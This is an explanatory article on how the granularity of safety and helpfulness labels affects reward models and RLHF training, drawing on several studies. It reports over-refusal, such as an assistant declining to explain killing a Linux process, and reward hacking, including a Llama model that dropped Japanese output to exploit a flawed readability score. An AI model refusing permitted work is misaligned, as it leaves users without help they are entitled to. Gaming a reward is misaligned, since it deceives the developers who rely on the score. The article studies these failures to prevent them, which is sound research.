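# How the Granularity of Safety and Helpfulness Labels Shapes What Language Models Learn to Trade Off

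## What are coarse and fine labels, and how does training use them?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to answer requests usefully and decline those it should not help with. Much of this later training uses labels, which are judgements of how good an answer is, recorded in a fixed form by people or other language models. A helpfulness label may be a score from one to five or a ranking of two answers, while a safety label may be only a yes or no. Developers often use both kinds of label for the same model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, DeepSeek-AI compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and labelled single answers "safe" or "unsafe".

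Label granularity is how finely a label distinguishes between answers. A yes/no verdict is coarse because it puts every answer into one of two bins, while a score with many grades is finer. When one objective has coarse labels and another has fine ones, the trained model might trade off the objectives in a way its developers never chose. It might refuse too many requests, or earn high scores for answers that are no better. Whether and how either happens depends on how training uses the labels.

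### From judgements to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for how good the answer is. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting far from the model it started as.

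So the raters' opinions reach the policy only as a number. A rater may have thought an answer was fine except for its fourth sentence, but if the form offered only two boxes, the reward model learns only which one was ticked. The same is true when a language model does the rating. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a set-up for harmless prompts in which the reward is an average of two signals, one from a reward model that scores helpful answers higher and one from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the answer is a refusal.

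A reward model learns from labels through a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong its predictions are. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. Each kind of label has its own loss function. Below, $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

For a pairwise comparison, in which a rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry loss:

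$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model behind it, the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the difference is 0, each answer wins half the time. If it is 1, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and if it is 2, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no natural zero.

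For a numerical score $s$ on a single answer, developers can use the squared error:

$$L = \big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2$$

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, train reward models this way on helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. Here the raters' scale sets both the zero point and the size of each step.

For a yes/no label $t$, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

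$$L = -\big[\,t \log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\,\big], \qquad p = \sigma\big(r(x, y)\big)$$

The output $p$ is the reward model's estimated probability that the label is yes. Lambert gives this loss for correct or incorrect solutions, and it works the same way for safe or unsafe answers. The three losses produce numbers in different units, which matters when developers add those numbers together.

There remains the step from rewards to changes in the policy. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for training models to reason, compares answers with one another. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt (16 of them in *DeepSeek-R1*), each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the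 algorithm computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is how far an answer scored above or below its group's average, in units of the group's spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the size of the advantage determines the strength of the update.

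Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If half of the attempts are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each of the others has about −0.26. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. Such ties are more likely with a two-level label than with a hundred-level one. Lambert notes that dividing by the spread also enlarges the advantages in groups whose rewards hardly vary, and one variant of GRPO leaves out the division for that reason.

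### What "fine-grained" can mean

Researchers call labels fine-grained for at least three different reasons, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

In the simplest sense, a label's granularity is the number of levels it has. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares two-, three- and five-level versions of the same preference judgement. Developers often collect more levels than they use. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators whether the preferred answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to Liu and colleagues, it then merged the top two grades and discarded the comparisons in the other two. Lambert describes a similar practice in Anthropic's early work, where raters used an eight-point preference scale but the reward model was trained only on which answer had won. Only the granularity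 kept in the training loss can affect the model.

A label can also be finer because it covers less text. Most labels apply to a whole answer, but for mathematical reasoning, some developers train what Lambert calls process reward models on labels that mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. A label on the outcome alone does not identify faulty steps when the final answer is correct. In safety, a similar label would mark the one sentence that reveals too much in an otherwise harmless answer.

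Labels can also be finer because they cover more criteria, which are separate questions about the same answer. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' dataset scored every answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A rubric goes further, listing criteria that developers often write for one particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Five items are hard rules, such as that the answer names exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. The other five are softer principles about things like clarity and needless detail.

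A label can be fine in one of these respects and coarse in another. A rubric with ten yes/no items is detailed, but each item has only two possible verdicts. Step-by-step labels rate each small piece of an answer separately, but with only three grades. A result showing that step labels improve mathematical reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a safety label should have five levels.

Whether to judge answers singly or in pairs is a separate decision. A pointwise label is a verdict or score on one answer, while a pairwise comparison says which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Data from Wang and colleagues suggest that comparisons can capture differences that scores miss, even though a basic comparison has only two outcomes. Their annotators scored two answers on a five-point scale and then compared them, choosing among six strengths of preference with no option for a tie. The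 difference in helpfulness scores correlated closely with the preference (0.90), but among pairs with identical helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of cases.

Some of that is surely chance, because three people who must pick a side and do so at random will all agree a quarter of the time. The rest suggests that a comparison can distinguish between answers that receive the same score on a five-point scale. Conversely, 7.4% of pairs showed no overall preference even though their scores differed by a point or more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to annotators' opposing preferences cancelling out. A comparison doesn't show whether either answer was good, since annotators can prefer one wrong answer to another.

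### Two ways for training to go wrong

Over-refusal means declining, wholly or in part, a request that the model could have answered safely. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains an alarming verb. Early chat models did refuse such questions. Lambert quotes an assistant that was asked a nearly identical question and would not explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being".

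Over-refusal rates depend on whether partial refusals are counted. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals of safe prompts as over-refusals, as well as full ones. The five-level refusal scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* has a grade for answers that hedge, leave out key details, or turn down the exact request and offer a safe alternative. A yes/no count of outright refusals would miss all of these. Two studies may therefore report different over-refusal rates because their labels have different granularity.

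Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a harmless case. As DeepSeek-AI trained its model with a helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising but the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. According to the company, a reward model with systematic errors gives high scores to answers that people would not prefer, and the model being trained learns to produce them. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training.

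Over-refusal is reward hacking if the reward model wrongly scores refusals as good answers. It isn't reward hacking if refusals score well because raters preferred them. In that case the reward measured what it was meant to, and the fault lies with the instructions to the raters.

### Five answers about parked cars

Suppose someone asks a model, "How do thieves usually get into parked cars?" The person may well be a worried car owner, but a thief could ask the same question. The table lists five answers that a policy might give, with invented numbers throughout. Helpfulness ($h$) and graded safety ($s$) run from 0 to 1. The last column shows the label the same raters would give if they could only mark each answer as safe (1) or not safe (0).

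| Answer | Content | Helpfulness $h$ | Graded safety $s$ | Yes/no safety label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Refusal, with advice on protecting a car | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | General overview | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Overview with one detail too specific | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| E | Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The two safety labels agree exactly on four of the five answers. They differ only on D, which has a graded safety of 0.7 but a coarse label of "no", the same label given to full instructions for breaking into a car.

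Coarse labels do not always lose this information. Suppose raters who could only choose "safe" or "unsafe" had split over D, with seven in ten calling it safe. Counting safe as 1 and unsafe as 0, their labels would average 0.7, and a reward model with enough examples could learn that figure from coarse labels as well as from fine ones. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons, assuming that labels on any scale average out to the true share of people who prefer one answer to the other. Under that assumption, coarse and fine labels lead to the same expected loss, and the advantage of fine labels is that they contain less noise when the dataset is limited. Consistent with this, reward models trained on finer labels in their experiments predicted preferences more accurately, on both familiar and new kinds of data.

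The raters in the table instead apply a rule that one detail too many makes an answer unsafe, so they all mark D with a 0. Collecting more of these labels will not recover the 0.7. The accuracy of a reward model also doesn't determine how the policy behaves after thousands of updates against it, because those updates push the policy toward whichever answers score highest. Suppose the five answers and everything the raters value in them stay the same. If the developers change only the resolution of the safety label, do they end up with a different model?

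## What do comparisons and scores each say about a tradeoff?

Of the five answers about parked cars, C and D are the hardest to choose between. D, the overview with one detail that is too specific, is more helpful than C but less safe. If the developers want the highest total of helpfulness and graded safety, C is the better choice, with 1.7 to D's 1.5. If C's helpfulness were 0.4 instead of 0.7, its total would fall to 1.4 and D would be the better choice, but the five answers would still rank in the same order on both helpfulness and safety. A developer who had only those two rankings could not tell whether C or D had the higher total.

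Rankings are ordinal data, which show only the order of the answers, while cardinal data also show how large the differences are. This distinction is separate from whether raters judge answers singly or in pairs, since a rater comparing two answers can also say how much better one is.

A rater who compares C with D overall, instead of on each quality separately, weighs the qualities in their head and so settles the tradeoff for this prompt. The problem of weighing gains against losses returns when a change to the policy improves its answers to some prompts and worsens its answers to others.

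### Why an order is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the difficulty with two models and three prompts. Model A is better on one prompt, where it avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B is better on the other two by 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far more valuable because B's improvements total only 0.4 units.

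No algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the model that its developer would most prefer. The proof needs just two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one prompt. Two developers who agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more would label every pair of answers identically. The algorithm would therefore give them the same model, and one of them would have preferred the other model. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too.

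The theorem rules out an algorithm that always succeeds, but it doesn't establish how often an algorithm fails. When one model is at least as good as another on every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it. But training does seem to make some answers worse while improving others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may come from noise in the labels rather than a real conflict between prompts.

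Developers can derive scores from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a larger difference in score produces a more lopsided vote, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how often raters choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum object that a lopsided vote doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would also choose accurate health advice over dangerous advice. Because the votes are equally lopsided, the model treats the two improvements as equally large.

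They add that most datasets compare any given pair only once, so there is no frequency to observe. A reward model can partly compensate by pooling similar pairs. The objection about spelling and health advice is harder to answer because it applies however much data there is.

### Prompts as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use voting theory to study how much worse a model can be when its developers have only comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a set $S$ of strategies for answering, and later training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. Since the model cannot tell all prompts apart, it has to use the same strategy for many of them. The choice resembles an election, with prompts as voters and strategies as candidates. According to earlier work they cite, standard training on human preferences is equivalent to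 a Borda count, in which a candidate earns one point on each ballot for every rival ranked below it.

Their example of this failure can be adapted to parked cars. Suppose the policy treats three prompts alike, although the raters know two come from car owners and one from a thief. The table gives invented values for each answer.

| Answer | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Thief | Total value | Borda points |
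|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| General overview | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The overview has the highest total value but is nobody's first choice, so full instructions win the vote. With two thieves and one owner, the overview would still have the highest total, at 2.5, but refusal would win. Without information about the strength of preferences, a policy can therefore be pushed towards harmful compliance or over-refusal, depending on which kind of prompt is more common.

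Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons, there is some objective on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{|S|}$. This holds even if comparisons are unlimited and the raters make no mistakes.

Raters' mistakes can help show how far apart two answers are in value, if raters choose the worse answer more often when the values are close. Earlier work showed that this information is enough to find the best policy when raters follow the usual Bradley–Terry model, where an answer's chance of winning depends on the exponential of its value. Zhao and colleagues show that this result depends on that exact form. If the chance of winning is instead proportional to the value itself, the factor can grow at least as fast as $|S|$. Developers rarely have a way to check which form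 their raters follow.

These are worst cases, for objectives constructed specifically for the proofs. Zhao and colleagues expect safety training to suffer less than reasoning training. In reasoning training, raters tend to mark down habits such as backtracking, which help across many problems but look like wasted effort on any problem the model has already solved.

The remedies they suggest are surprisingly coarse. One is to have raters declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. If gaps of 0.2 or less in the table count as ties, worth half a point to each answer, the overview wins with 4.5 points, against 3 for full instructions and 1.5 for refusal. They warn that this works only for problems where a rough idea of success is enough.

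The other remedy is to add a few cardinal judgements. With a suitable algorithm, a number proportional to $\log^2 |S|$ is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. Each judgement could be as simple as a yes/no label that flags a single answer as especially poor. Such labels can supply information that no number of ordinal comparisons contains.

### Prices as labels

Whitfill and Slocum's own remedy is to ask raters for a price, a technique that economists call willingness to pay. The rater picks the better of two answers and states the most they would spend to get it instead of the worse one. If $y'$ is the better answer, $y$ the worse one and $w$ the price, the reward model learns by minimising

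$$L = \big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2$$

This procedure finds the most preferred model if there is enough data and the scores reflect true value. The scores need a common unit across prompts but not a common zero point, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which model is best.

Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, priced over 25,000 pairs of answers. They reported that naming a price added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per item. In one pair with a high price (6.34), the question was about common data structures and the worse answer was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low price (0.13), both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative.

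Only one rater priced each training item, and on a small shared set the raters agreed about 67% of the time. Even so, a model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. The prices evidently contain a signal that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't recover. It is less clear whether that signal is importance, because the test measured how well each model predicted prices, and only the first model had learned from them.

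Whitfill and Slocum also note that the prices are more tightly bunched than the logistic curve they say the Bradley–Terry model implies. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise in the choice between two particular answers and does not specify how values are spread across thousands of different pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained models on the prices, using a version of DPO that fits the price instead of the choice. In one experiment the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say directly which model they preferred. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 trials, against 83.29% for ordinary DPO. Comparisons alone were therefore usually right, and the failure the theorem describes was fairly uncommon. The gap may overstate the benefit of prices, since they piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after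 seeing promising results.

In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact values, prices did better still, raising the trained policy's mean reward by 50%. Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prices from human raters, which are not exact. It ranked 51.6% of held-out pairs correctly, against 51.1% with ordinary DPO, both close to chance. When pairs counted in proportion to their price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Prices helped on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and hurt on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%), as expected if they direct training towards what matters. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on prices had a win rate of 5.9%, against 3.8% with ordinary DPO.

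The size of the benefit is uncertain, because price-weighted accuracy ranged from 28.2% to 75.6% depending on how strongly training held the model to its starting point. Training on prices still gave higher price-weighted accuracy than training on plain choices at every setting. None of the measures counted refusals or harmful answers.

The proof assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent. It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to every rater. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation. This corrects for someone who names high prices for everything, but it would also shrink the prices of someone who happened to see more serious errors. The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that real and hypothetical payments are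 not very different.

For safety, a larger problem is that prices may leave out harm to other people. Raters who state what they would spend to get a better answer are in the position of a user. A car thief might pay well for full instructions, while the owner loses the car. The theorem is about the developer's preferences, which could include such harm, so a developer would have to ask raters for prices on the public's behalf.

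### Would a five-point scale do as well?

Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because 1/5 "is not meaningfully 5 times less good than 5/5", but in their own mathematics only differences matter, not ratios. A five-point score would therefore be good enough if each step were worth the same amount on every prompt. Raters have little reason to use the scale that way when its points stand for phrases like "mostly helpful" and "perfectly helpful".

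On a five-point scale, the largest difference between two answers is four points and the smallest is one, so no improvement can count more than four times as much as another. In the medical example, the ratio was 500 to 1. Averaging several raters' scores allows smaller differences, but a catastrophic error still can't lower an answer's score by more than four points.

More levels would loosen this limit if raters used them, but language models acting as raters mostly don't. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 15,406 answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 33 to 37 of the values, and most of its scores were multiples of five. Given how often each value appeared, the scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with 3 to 4 for a five-point scale.

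When judges gave yes/no verdicts, the top score was tied in 77 to 78% of prompts. These figures depend on taking each judge's single most likely verdict. Gondara and colleagues point out that using the probability of each verdict instead would make even a yes/no label almost continuous.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) presents a theorem about what yes/no labels hide about distances. Cole treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If a model's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean one unit above the cutoff and a standard deviation of one unit, about 84% of its answers pass. If both were two units, 84% would still pass, but the failures would be, on average, twice as far below the cutoff.

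A second cutoff, which adds a third grade, separates the two cases. If it is one unit below the first, 2.3% of answers fall below it in the narrow distribution and 6.7% in the wide one. Cole proves that a third grade always removes this ambiguity when scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed.

To check this, Cole used a judge that scored answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria, and stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. No stretch changed the pattern of yes/no verdicts. With three grades, a statistical test that knew both distributions could detect every stretch at least 96.5% of the time from 1,024 answers. Cole built these stretches by hand, and a search found no exact examples arising in ordinary training. Some changes would go undetected with any number of grades, such as a flattering style that raises every criterion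 in the same proportions as real improvement would.

### The same answers, rated and compared

The theory gives reasons to expect that scores and comparisons will produce different reward models. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on the scores and comparisons described earlier. In that data, 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores still drew a consistent preference.

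Raters had difficulty agreeing on how strong a preference was. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart. Also dropping the 22% of pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878, above the 0.791 for helpfulness scores. Because removing discordant judgements is bound to increase agreement, the raw figure is a better guide to how consistently people grade their preferences.

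A plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores those grades. Wang and colleagues compared it with two losses that use them, writing $m$ for the strength of the preference (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better):

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, requires a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as training the reward model on a "much better" pair three times. The next table gives results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the reward model should score the better one higher. Its safety category pairs refusals of unsafe requests with answers that comply.

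| Training of the reward model | Overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Using the strength of preference improved the safety score by about three or four points. The margin loss did better than the plain loss on safety but worse on reasoning, and the two were level overall. Regression and the scaled loss performed nearly equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Combining the formats did better than using either alone. Extrapolating from the regression model through the combined one raised the overall score to 94.1, then the highest of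 more than 140 reward models on the benchmark.

The safety column should be read with care because Wang and colleagues' dataset excludes unsafe content. Their reward models learned about unsafe requests only indirectly, from general judgements of quality and from the underlying language model's earlier training. The four-point gain is therefore evidence about grading helpfulness, but not direct evidence about grading safety.

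A better reward model also doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. When Wang and colleagues trained policies with DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, each with an uncertainty of about three points. Whitfill and Slocum's prices appeared to make more difference, possibly because weights of 1, 2 or 3 let one pair count at most three times as much as another, while prices can differ by far more.

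Gondara and colleagues also found that the scoring format had little effect on the final model. They used one judge's scores to select training examples and fine-tuned 66 models. Models trained on selected examples generally beat those trained on random ones, but no format clearly beat another. Models trained on examples selected by yes/no verdicts did worse than models trained on examples selected by five-point scores in all 12 comparisons, but the differences were too small for the experiment to confirm. Selecting the best examples only requires ranking them, so this is a weak test of whether the distances between scores matter.

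### What grades add to a comparison

Liu and colleagues proved that finer grades reduce noise if raters' labels are right on average. For example, suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers. A two-way choice gives a label of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of 0.16. If raters can also choose a tie, worth 0.5, the label can instead be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

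Liu and colleagues used simulated raters to test how the number of levels in the labels affects a small Llama reward model. Its accuracy on unfamiliar data was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with exact probabilities. Most of the gain from two levels to exact probabilities therefore came from adding the third level.

Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. Grades defined this way estimate more precisely how many people would prefer an answer, but they don't measure how much the outcome matters. Fixing a spelling mistake and fixing dangerous health advice would both deserve the top grade, because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer.

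The margin and scaled losses treat a grade as something closer to strength, but then someone has to choose the numbers. It is hard to say why "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better" and not ten times. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid the choice by learning the boundaries between grades from the data. Their method, ordinal regression, divides the possible score differences into intervals, one for each grade. If "slightly better" covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and $s$ is the difference between the two answers' scores, the probability of that grade is

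$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(1.5 - s) - \sigma(0.5 - s)$$

For $s = 1$, this is about 24%. Training adjusts the boundaries and the reward model together to make the raters' grades as probable as possible. It also needs a penalty on large boundary values. Without one, a model that already places every example in the right interval could keep lowering its loss by scaling up all the scores and boundaries together.

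On RewardBench, the version with symmetric boundaries made 282 errors, 35% fewer than the 433 made by plain Bradley–Terry with the same Llama model and data. When it ranked the wrong answer higher, the average gap between the scores was 87% smaller than for Bradley–Terry. The smaller gap is impressive only if the two models' scores have a similar spread, because compressing all of a model's scores also shrinks the gaps.

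The symmetric version had mixed safety results compared with the losses that use hand-set numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues tried six combinations of language model and dataset. The symmetric version had the best safety score in five of them on the RM-Bench benchmark, but in only two on RewardBench.

They also shifted raters' grades by one level, and the reward model's accuracy hardly changed even when they shifted every label, because the learned boundaries absorbed the shift. This is useful when raters are consistently too generous or too harsh. It also shows that the method relies little on what a grade is called. Raters supply the order of the grades, but the distances between them come largely from the assumed shape of the raters' noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

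### When four scores become one winner

Once developers merge several scales into one, adding more levels to that scale cannot restore the distinctions they removed. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has four answers to each of 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored every answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Many developers train on a simpler version with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer per prompt. Wang and colleagues describe one such version, whose makers averaged each answer's four scores, chose the answer with the highest average, and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected answer.

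*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examines what this choice favours by re-scoring 500 random pairs with three other reward models. Two general-purpose models scored the chosen answer above the other in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third model, trained on a separate safety dataset, did so in only 45.2%, significantly below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033).

The tilt against safety is slight, at 24 pairs fewer than chance would give, and it was measured with only one safety scorer. But a random sample probably includes many harmless prompts, where neither answer is dangerous and the safety scorer's preference means little. Including those pairs would make any conflict in the other pairs look smaller. The result is consistent with the paper's interpretation that the single winner reflects a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety that nobody using the dataset chose.

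Averaging the four scores fixes how much each quality counts, so dividing the average into a hundred levels would not change the tradeoff. Developers who keep the scores separate can weight them differently, although none of the four measures safety directly.

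## How does a label's scale become a hidden weight?

Developers who keep helpfulness and safety as separate labels still have to combine them, because training needs a single advantage for each answer. They usually add the rewards, perhaps after multiplying each by a weight, and apply GRPO to the total. Even if both weights are 1, the reward that varies more among the answers to a prompt has more influence on the advantage, and that variation depends partly on the scale of the labels.

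### Spread as influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express this influence as a correlation. Suppose the total reward is the sum of several rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, and $A$ is the advantage that GRPO computes from the total. Their Theorem 1 states:

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ across the answers to one prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. $X_i$ is the sum of the covariances between reward $i$ and each of the other rewards. It is positive if the others tend to rise with reward $i$ and negative if they tend to fall as it rises. A correlation of 1 means the advantage increases exactly linearly with the reward.

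The theorem holds because the advantage is the total reward, shifted and rescaled, so it has the same correlation with $R_i$ as the total reward does. The theorem assumes an infinite group, but the formula also holds in a group of eight if all the quantities are computed from that group.

When the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and reward $i$'s correlation with the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. A reward with three times the spread of another therefore has three times the correlation.

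An example in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows what $X_i$ adds. Four answers each have three rewards, and the third reward's variance makes up 91.1% of the total variance. From the paper's figures, the first two rewards each have a standard deviation of about 0.42, against 3.94 for the total, so each would have a correlation of 0.11 with the advantage if it were independent of the others. But the first two rise and fall almost together, and both are slightly correlated with the third, so each one's correlation with the advantage is about 0.31, compared with 0.98 for the third reward.

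Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, turn the same arithmetic into an explicit weight. Adding weighted rewards and then normalising the total gives the same advantage as normalising each reward separately and multiplying it by

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

The developer chooses $w_i$, but $\sigma_i$ depends on the labels and on the answers the policy wrote. Because $\sigma$ depends on every reward, raising the weight on safety also changes the effective weight on helpfulness, usually lowering it.

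### A model that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect by training three small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy Japanese text is to read. In the training run they plot, jReadability consistently varied more than BLEURT. After training, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's translations with those of the original model.

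| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | Rewards added | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Normalised separately | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | Rewards added | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Normalised separately | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | Rewards added | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
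| | Normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Adding the rewards made every model's output more readable and less accurate. Llama avoided difficult Japanese words to the point of using no Japanese. One of its "translations" paraphrased part of the source in English, yet scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT.

Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its original scale. All three models kept or improved their BLEURT scores with MO-GRPO, and their win rates were the highest in the experiment.

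The result also depended on a flaw in the readability score, which wrongly rewarded English text. A parallel test on Chinese separates the effect of this flaw from that of the weighting. Llama produced non-Chinese output 14.7% of the time before training, 68.7% after training on added rewards, and 5.6% after training on separately normalised rewards. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese text, the two post-training rates fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the win rates were close (71.5% and 74.0%). The score's larger spread had given the model a stronger incentive to exploit the flaw.

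In another test, they normalised the rewards with a fixed mean and standard deviation measured on older data. This also prevented the reward hacking, so the benefit seems to come from putting the rewards on comparable scales, which doesn't require recomputing the scale for every group.

### Eight answers, three ways of combining the labels

The same arithmetic applies to safety and helpfulness. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and seven are safe. If safe answers are labeled 1 and unsafe answers 0, the safety label has a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Raters score helpfulness from 1 to 5 and give the safe answers 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the unsafe answer 3. Helpfulness then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The two rewards are uncorrelated because the unsafe answer has average helpfulness.

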